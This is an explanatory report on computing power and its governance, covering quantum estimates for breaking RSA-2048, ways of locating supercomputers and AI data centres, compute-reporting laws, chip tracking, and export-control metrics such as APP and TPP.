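Algorithms mattered more before 2019. A 2012 estimate was 1,100 million qubit-days. Gidney and Ekerå recalculated it with the 2012 algorithm and their own error correction and got 850 million, compared with 5.9 million for their own algorithm. So the algorithm accounts for a factor of about 140 and error correction for very little. However, the 2012 estimate also assumed much faster control electronics, so this comparison understates the progress in error correction.

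In 2026 the savings came from hardware assumptions instead of the algorithm. Pappalardo and colleagues use 1,433 logical qubits, slightly more than Gidney, so their fortyfold reduction comes entirely from the assumed hardware and its codes. Webster and colleagues also base their algorithm on Gidney's. This fits Gidney's remark that he saw no way to achieve another tenfold reduction without changing the physical assumptions.

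Two papers from November 2026 improve the algorithm, but mainly by reducing the number of Toffoli gates. These gates flip one qubit if two others are both 1, and they take up most of the running time. Gidney's algorithm needs 6.5 billion of them. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* describes a way to factor RSA-2048 with fewer. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* used a language model to search for better circuits, which trade off the number of gates against the number of logical qubits.

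**How realistic are the newest estimates?** A cat qubit stores its state in light inside a tiny circuit. More light makes flips between 0 and 1 exponentially rarer and the other type of error only slightly more common, so the code has to correct only the second type. This is why Pappalardo and colleagues need just 16 physical qubits per logical qubit. But they assume a qubit goes about 100 years without a flip. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the company has reached an average of 44 minutes, less than a millionth of that. If a qubit flips about once an hour, the estimate rises to 45,000 qubits, which is still only a twentieth of Gidney's estimate.

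*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, criticizes the estimate by Webster and colleagues. It points out that each qubit would need ten connections, that the codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders, and that such a machine might be harder to build than a larger but simpler one. Google builds the simpler kind, but the criticism seems fair, and it partly applies to the other two estimates. Each saves qubits by requiring something that nobody has built at that scale. The figure of just under a million qubits is the safest one for a flat superconducting chip, and it is still more than 8,000 times the number in Willow.

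### Would a quantum computer speed up AI training?

The quantum computer imagined by Hoefler and colleagues would train a large AI model far more slowly than Colossus 2, although people often claim that quantum computers will speed up AI. At 10,500 operations a second, it would take about 10^15 years to complete the training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the comparison of data centres. Colossus 2 would take about ten days at FP16. Nobody has found a quadratic speedup for the whole run, but even with one, the quantum computer would need 2.2 × 10^13 operations, which would take 67 years.

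This quantum computer would also be slow to load data. It would need 19 minutes to read the weights of Llama 2 70B, which an H100 can read from its memory in 0.04 seconds. Training changes the weights after every step, and rereading them 100,000 times would alone take three and a half years.

Some quantum algorithms for machine learning could exponentially speed up linear algebra, which AI relies on. They store a list of numbers as amplitudes, so 30 qubits can hold a billion numbers. But loading a billion arbitrary numbers takes about a billion steps, and measuring the qubits gives only 30 bits. Kammerlander and colleagues note that the speedup remains only if the data has a structure that allows fast loading and the user needs just a small part of the answer.

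Fast loading can also help an ordinary computer. In 2018, Ewin Tang studied a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It relied on a data structure for loading customers' ratings into amplitudes. Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer sample ratings at random, favoring the largest ones, and make similar recommendations from a modest sample. The classical method was still slower than the quantum one, but no longer exponentially so. Researchers soon found classical counterparts for several other quantum machine-learning algorithms. Tang's approach works when a few underlying patterns explain most of the data, as with people's tastes, so it doesn't rule out all quantum speedups in linear algebra.

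The best recent case for quantum machine learning is *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026). It presents a proof that a small quantum computer can classify and summarize huge datasets by processing random samples one at a time, and that a classical machine must be exponentially larger to match its accuracy. The quantum computer doesn't store the samples, which avoids the usual loading problem. The proof holds for any classical algorithm, so a discovery like Tang's can't overturn it.

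However, the advantage is in the size of the machine. The result does not apply to a classical computer with enough memory, and AI companies have a great deal of memory. The quantum computer must still take in each sample, which it does much more slowly than a classical computer can. Classifying and summarizing data are also much narrower tasks than training a large language model. The result could matter for data streams too large to store, but it gives no reason to expect faster training of the AI models that companies build today.

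### Why qubits and exaFLOP/s have no exchange rate

The quantum computer in these examples, with 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond operations, has enough qubits to run Gidney's algorithm. Doing the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates one after another would take 18 hours. LineShine would need nearly 50 million years to factor the same key, so the quantum computer is about 20 billion times as fast at this task. At FP16 multiplication, it is about a millionth of a billionth as fast as LineShine.

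The ratio also changes with the size of the problem. By the growth rates given earlier, the quantum computer's advantage at factoring is about 200 million times larger for a 2,048-bit key than for a 1,024-bit one. Which of two problems is harder can also depend on the type of computer. Elliptic-curve keys of 256 bits are at least as hard to break as RSA-2048 for ordinary computers, but Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their quantum computer could break one in about an hour and RSA-2048 in three days.

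In practice, quantum computers and AI chips can't substitute for each other. An error-corrected quantum computer needs ordinary computing power for decoding, but Babbush and colleagues expect this to take thousands of processor cores, a tiny fraction of what LineShine has. Restricting sales of the largest classical machines would therefore do little to stop someone from breaking RSA with a quantum computer, and restrictions on quantum computers would not slow AI training.

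## How large machines are found and counted

Governments that want to restrict large machines need to know which ones exist, how powerful they are, and who uses them for what. Each of these requires different evidence. A satellite photograph can show a data centre under construction but not which chips go inside, and an export licence can name the chips but not who rents them a year later.

### What owners tell the TOP500

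The TOP500 relies on owners and manufacturers to enter their machines. In its call for entries, TOP500 (2026) asks for the manufacturer, the site, the year of installation, the processors, the memory, and the type of customer and work, such as "geophysics". For the November list, owners had to enter a new machine by 24 October and finish installing it by 1 November. They send the HPL score to Jack Dongarra, one of the list's editors.

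The rules exclude programs that imitate floating-point arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so a machine that reached 10^18 FLOP/s that way would not count as exascale. They don't mention emulating FP64 on low-precision floating-point circuits such as FP8.

The editors compare each entry with other information. They also pick a random sample of the 500 machines and ask the suppliers to put them directly in touch with the sites. They may verify a score independently, and they exclude any machine assembled mainly to get on the list. The editors don't inspect every site, so the checking is light. But a false claim to have an exascale machine would be hard to sustain, because outside researchers use most of these machines and publish what they ran on them.

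An entry is therefore good evidence that a machine exists and can run at least as fast as its score. The machine may be faster, because owners can run HPL on only part of it. Aurora's score, for example, comes from 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes. An entry contains little information about what the machine is used for, because the owner describes the work in a word or two.

### China's unlisted machines

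In November 2019, China had 228 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list and the United States had 117. China's count fell to 104 by November 2023. By November 2026, China had 18 and ranked seventh, while the United States led with 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). This long, steady decline is consistent with owners no longer submitting new machines, because old entries drop off only gradually as the score needed to make the list rises.

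China kept building large machines. The press reported in October 2021 that two of them, New Sunway and Tianhe-3, had passed 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL that spring, a year before Frontier became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 list. Chinese researchers have since published work done on both, including the study of ageing reactor steel. Those papers leave little doubt that the machines exist, but the evidence on their speed is weaker because the papers don't include an HPL score that outsiders can check.

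Owners can have such a score without publishing it. The Next Platform (2025) reports that China's national laboratories boycott the list even if they run HPL while testing a new machine. It adds that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also boycotts the list, so a machine's absence doesn't necessarily mean that its owner is keeping it secret.

The usual explanation for China's silence is fear of American export restrictions, though nobody outside China knows the reason. In April 2021, the United States put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its list of restricted buyers, including the Shenzhen centre where LineShine now runs. LineShine uses Chinese processors and a Chinese network, so its owner may have risked less by submitting it.

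In November 2025, TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* counted four exascale systems, three in the United States and one in Europe. Seven months later LineShine, a Chinese machine that TOP500 describes as "a previously unlisted system", entered the list in first place. Designing a processor and network and building a machine from them takes years, so most of that work must have happened while the list showed no Chinese exascale machine.

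The TOP500 therefore cannot reliably show that a country lacks a machine. It is also a poor guide to national trends, because China's exascale count rose from zero to one when an owner submitted an entry. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026) words the claim more carefully, calling the five "the only publicly verified exascale computers". LineShine's entry has not brought back regular reporting. According to the TOP500 notes for November, China reported no other big system.

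### Looking from outside

Epoch AI's researchers find AI data centres through news reports, company announcements, social media and their own earlier work, so their count doesn't depend on owners volunteering a score. In one example Epoch AI describes, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for Meta's Prometheus site.

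In these images, the researchers can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. To count the fans, the researchers buy sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment roughly indicates how much power they can draw. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI estimates that these towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, using a model based on specifications for hundreds of cooling products. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 212 megawatts.

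A data center's backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less. Permits also show what a company plans to build, which may change.

Sales records showing who bought which chips help identify the chips in a building. They also provide an estimate of the world total, which is needed to calculate the known sites' share.

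### From megawatts to chips

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is an unusually well-documented example. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power each building can draw, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Cooling, lighting and power supplies use part of that, so at sites that don't belong to the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI usually divides the total by 1.4 to estimate the power for computing equipment.

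The chips are mostly Nvidia B200s, which draw up to 1,200 watts each in the servers used there. The rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment bring the total to 1.74 times that.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power supply per building | 147 MW / 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Eight buildings | 8 × 105 MW | 840 MW (Epoch AI gives 824) |
| Power per chip, with everything around it | 1,200 W × 1.74 | 2,088 W |
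| Number of chips | 824,000,000 W / 2,088 W | About 395,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 5 × 10^15 / 1.979 × 10^15 | About 2.5 |
| Total | 395,000 × 2.5 | About 1.0 million H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI's own total is 1.019 million, about 2 percent higher.

Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Abilene, that gives a range of 590 to 1,150 megawatts, or about 280,000 to 550,000 chips and 0.7 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This margin is probably too wide for a site with six sources on its power, and about right for one where the researchers have only a photograph.

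Uncertainty about the type of chip adds a separate error. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 824 megawatts would run about 567,000 H100s, a little over half the total in the table. When Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip, a wrong guess can therefore cause a larger error than misreading the cooling equipment.

Sites can also become much more powerful without looking much larger. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Electrical capacity would grow by two-thirds, but computing power would grow to about four and a half times its current level because Google would be installing newer chips. Someone who tracked only the cooling towers would miss most of the growth in computing power.

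### What the images miss

Epoch AI's tests of its cooling model are encouraging but limited. In the two cases where the researchers knew the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In other cases, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, but the researchers had used the same reference data to adjust the model. Based on the manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

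The researchers have also misread images. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. On some buildings they can measure almost nothing. Amazon's standard data centres, for example, have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Others cannot easily check the images independently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not the details of how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm with a similar model, sells its results to companies.

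Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the cooling equipment of a large AI data centre is hard to hide. This is convincing for sites of several hundred megawatts, but exascale supercomputers are much smaller. The five on the TOP500 draw between 16 and 42 megawatts, and Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. In China, a building often covers the substation, and researchers can't count on finding permits online. Satellite images might show LineShine's building to someone who already knew where to look, but they would be a poor way to find it.

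How a site is used is the hardest thing to learn from the images. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI can know a site's location, owner and approximate power without knowing who runs what on it.

### Legal duties to report

A government can also order owners to report. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or owned a large computing cluster for AI to report its location and total computing power. The order applied to clusters that were housed in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 billion bits a second, and had a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second for AI training. It also covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more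 than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

The order did not state a precision for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At 8 bits, reaching it takes about 50,500 H100s, or half as many at the advertised rate with sparsity. At 16 bits, it takes about 101,000. BIS's proposal excluded sparsity but also left the precision open. LineShine's peak at 16 bits is about a ninth of the threshold, so a reporting requirement with this threshold would not have covered the world's top-ranked supercomputer.

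Other laws count the operations in a training run. The current rules measure quite different things:

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, clusters | Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | Ended January 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023, models | Operations in training | 10^26 | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Operations in training | 10^25 | In force |
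| California's SB 53 | Operations in training | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Operations in training | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU data centre reporting | Power for computing equipment | 500 kilowatts | In force |

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose that risk. It must also record the computing power it used and show the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. The two state laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to tell the state which machines they used. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports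 to China*, reports that a draft federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model of 2024, falls on different sides of these thresholds. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run took about

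6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the American thresholds. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s. Their combined peak was 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second at 8 bits, a third of the 2023 cluster threshold.

A developer with a cluster below the threshold speed would not have had to report it, but could still have used it to train a very large model. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed, running at 40 percent of its peak, performs 10^26 operations in under ten months. A company that rents out a huge cluster may never train a model itself, in which case none of the training thresholds apply to it.

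A training run is also harder to check than a cluster. Months after training ends, an inspector can still count the chips, but only the developer has records of the number of operations. A regulator can repeat the calculation above if it knows the number of weights and tokens, but companies often keep both secret.

To save energy, the EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and related figures every year. This rule would cover any exascale machine in the EU unless its owner qualified for an exemption, such as the one for defence. But the reports don't list chips or FLOP/s.

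### Following the chips

If officials could verify where chips are, they could find clusters that no owner had reported. One method is to time a message from a trusted server to a chip and back, with the chip signing its reply using a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres from the server. Repeating the test from servers in different places can narrow down the chip's position.

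The result is imprecise because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait, where Epoch AI lists a large data centre.

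An owner who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. To make a smuggled chip seem closer, someone would have to send the signed reply from near the server, perhaps after copying the key out of the chip. Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced opponents could make a chip seem to be in a permitted place.

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a report about itself. The tool uses Nvidia's certificates to check that the chip is running approved internal software, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. The tool also records how busy each chip is and how much power it draws. In December 2025, Nvidia planned to offer its location check as an optional software update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would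 make Fleet Intelligence compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", which are companies that rent out AI chips.

Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to a customer who refuses. It says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about a quarter of the number at Abilene alone, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the H100. The check also can't show who is using a chip. Instead, the Commerce Department's remote-access rule of November 2026 leads operators to ask who their customers are.

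### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

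The committee's text of the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and location signals. If the department chose inspections, the chips would need no new technology.

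Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, which owners could prepare for, instead of surprise ones. Rehman, who has no legal training, worries that owners could move incriminating goods away before a visit. Smuggled chips, however, are already missing from the approved site, so the owner would more likely use the warning to bring some back or fill the racks with something else. Random inspections would make either deception harder.

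In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes the association's claim hard to defend for the newest chips, though the claim is more plausible for millions of older ones.

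Even perfect tracking of American chips would not have found LineShine, which contains none, and it would miss data centres that use only Huawei's chips.

### Quantum computers

There is no ranking of quantum computers comparable to the TOP500. The field has no agreed benchmark that works across all types of machine, and a ranking by number of qubits would put ibm_boston far above H2-1, even though H2-1 can run much larger circuits. People use several substitutes to track progress.

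Published papers are the main source of information about quantum computers. Almost everything known about the quality of Willow and Helios comes from the teams that built or used them. When a company rents out its machine over the internet, outsiders can also run tests themselves, such as the one by Proctor and colleagues. Both sources depend on an owner who wants publicity, and a military laboratory might not want it.

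The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, comes closest to an official assessment. It began in 2024 and asks whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than the machine costs to build and run. The assessment has three stages:

1. In Stage A, which takes six months, each company describes its design and explains why it should work.
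2. In Stage B, which takes a year, government experts examine the company's detailed plan for research and development, including its risks.
3. In Stage C, they test the company's hardware.

DARPA moved eleven companies to Stage B in November 2025. Its experts can see confidential designs, so they probably know more about these machines than any other outsiders. But DARPA announces which companies advance, not how their machines perform. Companies also volunteer for the programme, so it doesn't provide a count of machines and can't reveal a secret project in another country.

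Suppliers' sales can also help identify quantum computers being built. Superconducting quantum computers need special refrigerators that few companies make, and many of these refrigerators use helium-3, a rare gas. A large order suggests that somebody is building a machine, although physicists buy the same refrigerators for other experiments. Chinese companies now make their own refrigerators, and those sales are harder to track. The lasers and vacuum chambers in trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines have many other buyers, so their sales are weaker evidence. None of these purchases shows how often the qubits make errors.

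Satellites are little help in finding quantum computers, because today's machines fit in an ordinary laboratory. A superconducting one draws tens of kilowatts, mostly for its refrigerator, so it doesn't need a field of cooling towers, rows of large generators or its own substation. At 25 kilowatts, it would use about 1/1,700 as much power as LineShine and fall far below the EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold.

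A quantum computer that can break codes might be easier to find, depending on its design. Gidney estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 897,864 superconducting qubits. If engineers could fit 1,000 into each 25-kilowatt refrigerator, the machine would need about 900 refrigerators and 22 megawatts, half as much power as LineShine. Fitting more qubits into each refrigerator would make the machine smaller. The neutral-atom design by Cain and colleagues needs about 102,000 atoms, and the machine might fit in a single building with an ordinary power supply.

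The use of such a machine would be even harder to detect than the machine itself, because its owner could decrypt copies of messages recorded years earlier without the sender or recipient noticing. Still, a secret one probably doesn't exist today. It would need thousands of times as many qubits as Willow, with errors at least as rare, and its builders would have had to solve in secret many engineering problems that the companies are still working on in public.

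## How the law draws a line around powerful classical computers

Export rules use theoretical peak performance instead of HPL scores because an exporter needs to know before a sale whether the sale requires a licence. The rules must also specify which numerical precision counts and how to add up the performance of many chips. Governments have tried three formulas since the early 1990s, and each gives a very different result for Nvidia's H100.

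### Millions of theoretical operations per second

The measure of the 1990s was Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor, the formula was

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

where R is the peak rate in millions of operations per second and WL is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation counts as one and a 16-bit operation as half. In a machine with many processors, the later ones counted for less than the first, down to 30 percent in very large machines without shared memory.

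In 1996, the US government required a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By 2002 it had raised the limit for those countries to 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a hundred times as high, because ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a computer that the government classed as a weapon. An H100 does 67 million MTOPS at FP64 alone, about 350 times the 2002 limit.

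The formula was also awkward to apply because the discount for extra processors depended on how they shared memory and how fast their links were. A buyer could get around the limit by linking many computers that were each below it.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006, governments replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). They agreed on it in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus which arms and dual-use goods its members should control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines APP as an adjusted peak rate of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Its unit is the weighted teraFLOPS (WT):

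APP = 0.9 × (FP64 rate of vector processors) + 0.3 × (FP64 rate of all other processors)

Both rates are in teraFLOP/s. In the legal sense, a vector processor is a design from older supercomputers that works on lists of at least 64 numbers at a time. GPUs don't meet that definition, so an H100 gets a weight of 0.3 and an APP of 67 × 0.3, or about 20 WT. El Capitan's APP is about 846,000 WT.

APP is much easier to calculate than MTOPS, and it ignores the short numbers that scientific simulations can't use. But limits set in APP also become outdated as computers get faster. The Wassenaar limit for a computer started at 0.75 WT and rose to 1.5, 3, 8, 12.5, 16, 29 and then 70 WT by the early 2020s. Over those seven increases, the limit doubled roughly every two and a half years for about sixteen years. Without the increases, it would now cover very ordinary equipment. The processor in a Frontier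 node does 2 teraFLOP/s, so a server with two of them and no accelerators would have an APP of 1.2 WT, which is above the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT.

Today's limit of 70 WT corresponds to 233 teraFLOP/s at FP64 on anything but a vector processor. Four H100s working as one computer exceed it. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips is far better at training AI models, but its APP is only 3.3 WT because each B300 does only 1.39 teraFLOP/s at FP64. That is less than half the limit that applied before the increase to 12.5 WT. Raising or lowering the limit can't fix this, because APP counts only FP64 arithmetic, which makers of AI chips are removing.

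### Total Processing Performance

The United States introduced a separate measure for AI chips in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip could exchange at least 600 billion bytes a second with other chips and its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits per operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, with the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower links between chips, so it could sell the H800 there without a licence.

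A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 controls. BIS dropped the condition on links and gave the product of rate and bit length a name, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes a 2 because each step contains two operations. An H100 does about 494.5 trillion steps a second at FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. At FP8 it does twice as many steps on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. At FP64 the TPP is about 4,300, but exporters must use the highest TPP at any precision. They must also leave out sparsity, which would double the result.

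BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Only circuits made with the three-dimensional transistors of recent manufacturing processes count towards the area. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight separate chips, each would have a TPP of just under 2,000, well below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the original.

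The main US entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second entry covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | Links to other chips (billion bytes a second) | TPP | Density | On the 2022 list | On the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
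| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off, which keeps both TPP and density just under the limits. But it reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than an H100, and memory speed matters a great deal when a finished AI model answers questions. Because TPP counts only arithmetic, a chip designer can stay under the limit by cutting arithmetic and keeping the fast memory that the customer needs more. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, and a few months later said it would grant such licences.

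A TPP limit also becomes outdated as chips improve. The US government has kept its limit at 4,800 since 2022, while the best chips have gone from about 5,000 to 60,000 (the B300, at 4 bits). Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, is over the limit with a TPP of about 5,300. The US limit has stayed fixed while the Wassenaar limit has risen largely because their aims differ. Wassenaar members wanted to stop licensing ordinary servers, so they raised the APP limit as servers improved. The United States wanted to hold China at a fixed level, and a fixed limit gets stricter relative to the newest chips every year.

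### What US law calls a supercomputer

The 2022 controls also cover whole machines. US export rules define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at FP64, or 200 petaFLOP/s at FP32, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. According to a note to the definition, this volume is based on 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high, enough for 400 racks of 4 by 4 feet. The space between racks counts towards the volume.

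The legal limit is a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine. An exporter that knows its goods are for a supercomputer in China needs a licence even for many ordinary processors and computer parts that no chip threshold covers.

If El Capitan were in China, it would easily qualify, since its FP64 peak of 2,821 petaFLOP/s is 28 times the minimum. Its exact volume hardly matters, because one twenty-eighth of the machine would qualify by itself.

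A data centre with several buildings usually qualifies as a supercomputer many times over, even though the whole site is far larger than 41,600 cubic feet. The Stargate site in Abilene, for example, has about 395,000 B200 chips in eight buildings. Each chip performs 40 teraFLOP/s at FP64, so 2,500 of them reach 100 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, so 2,500 chips fill about 35 racks, which take up less than a tenth of the permitted volume. A small part of any one building is therefore a supercomputer, and nobody needs to decide whether the eight buildings are one system.

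The definition works less well when chips are further apart. If an owner puts one server with eight H100s in each rack and leaves half the floor for aisles, the permitted volume holds 200 racks and 1,600 chips, which do 107 petaFLOP/s at FP64. Slightly wider aisles would bring the hall below the limit, and a site with 100,000 H100s laid out the same way would also fall below it. That site would need a building of about 430,000 square feet and longer cables, but the added cost would not be prohibitive. The definition uses volume as a proxy for how closely the chips work together, which depends much more on the network than on the distance between racks.

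The FP32 alternative is useful now that chipmakers are cutting FP64 performance. It would take about 72,000 B300s to reach 100 petaFLOP/s at FP64, but only about 2,600 to reach 200 petaFLOP/s at FP32.

### Chips for China since January 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send listed AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, so officials refused them unless the applicant gave a strong reason for approval. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

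BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s, and BIS seems to have set both limits just above those figures. The H100 also qualifies, with a TPP of 15,800 and a memory speed of 3,350 GB/s. The B200 does not qualify, because its TPP is about 40,000. An exporter who wrongly included sparsity would calculate a TPP for the H100 above the 21,000 limit.

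The new policy still requires a licence, and the applicant must meet a long list of conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chip's specifications.
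- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- The applicant must list any remote users from seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The volume cap is half of a chip's American sales, so a chip designed only for China has a cap of zero. Under this policy, companies therefore have no reason to make another China-only chip like the H800.

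The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country applies for the same H100s, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still applies the presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

### The EU's own limits

The EU usually copies its control list from international bodies such as Wassenaar. These bodies decide by consensus, so any member can block a new entry, and Russia is a member of Wassenaar. According to National Law Review (2026), the European Commission in 2024 cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on new technologies, and proposed that EU member states agree on additions among themselves. The EU's 2025 list was the first to include entries agreed this way, among them chips with a TPP of at least 6,000 and some quantum computers.

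Regulation 2026/2288, which replaced the 2025 list on 20 November 2026, adds a lower band for chips. *Check your material master* (2026), by the customs software company AEB, places these chips under entry 3A501.

| Chip | TPP at least 6,000 | TPP from 1,600 to under 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Density needed | Any | At least 5.92 |
| Purpose | Any | Designed for data centres |
| In force since | November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |
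| Example | H100 (15,800) | A100 (4,992, density 6.0) |

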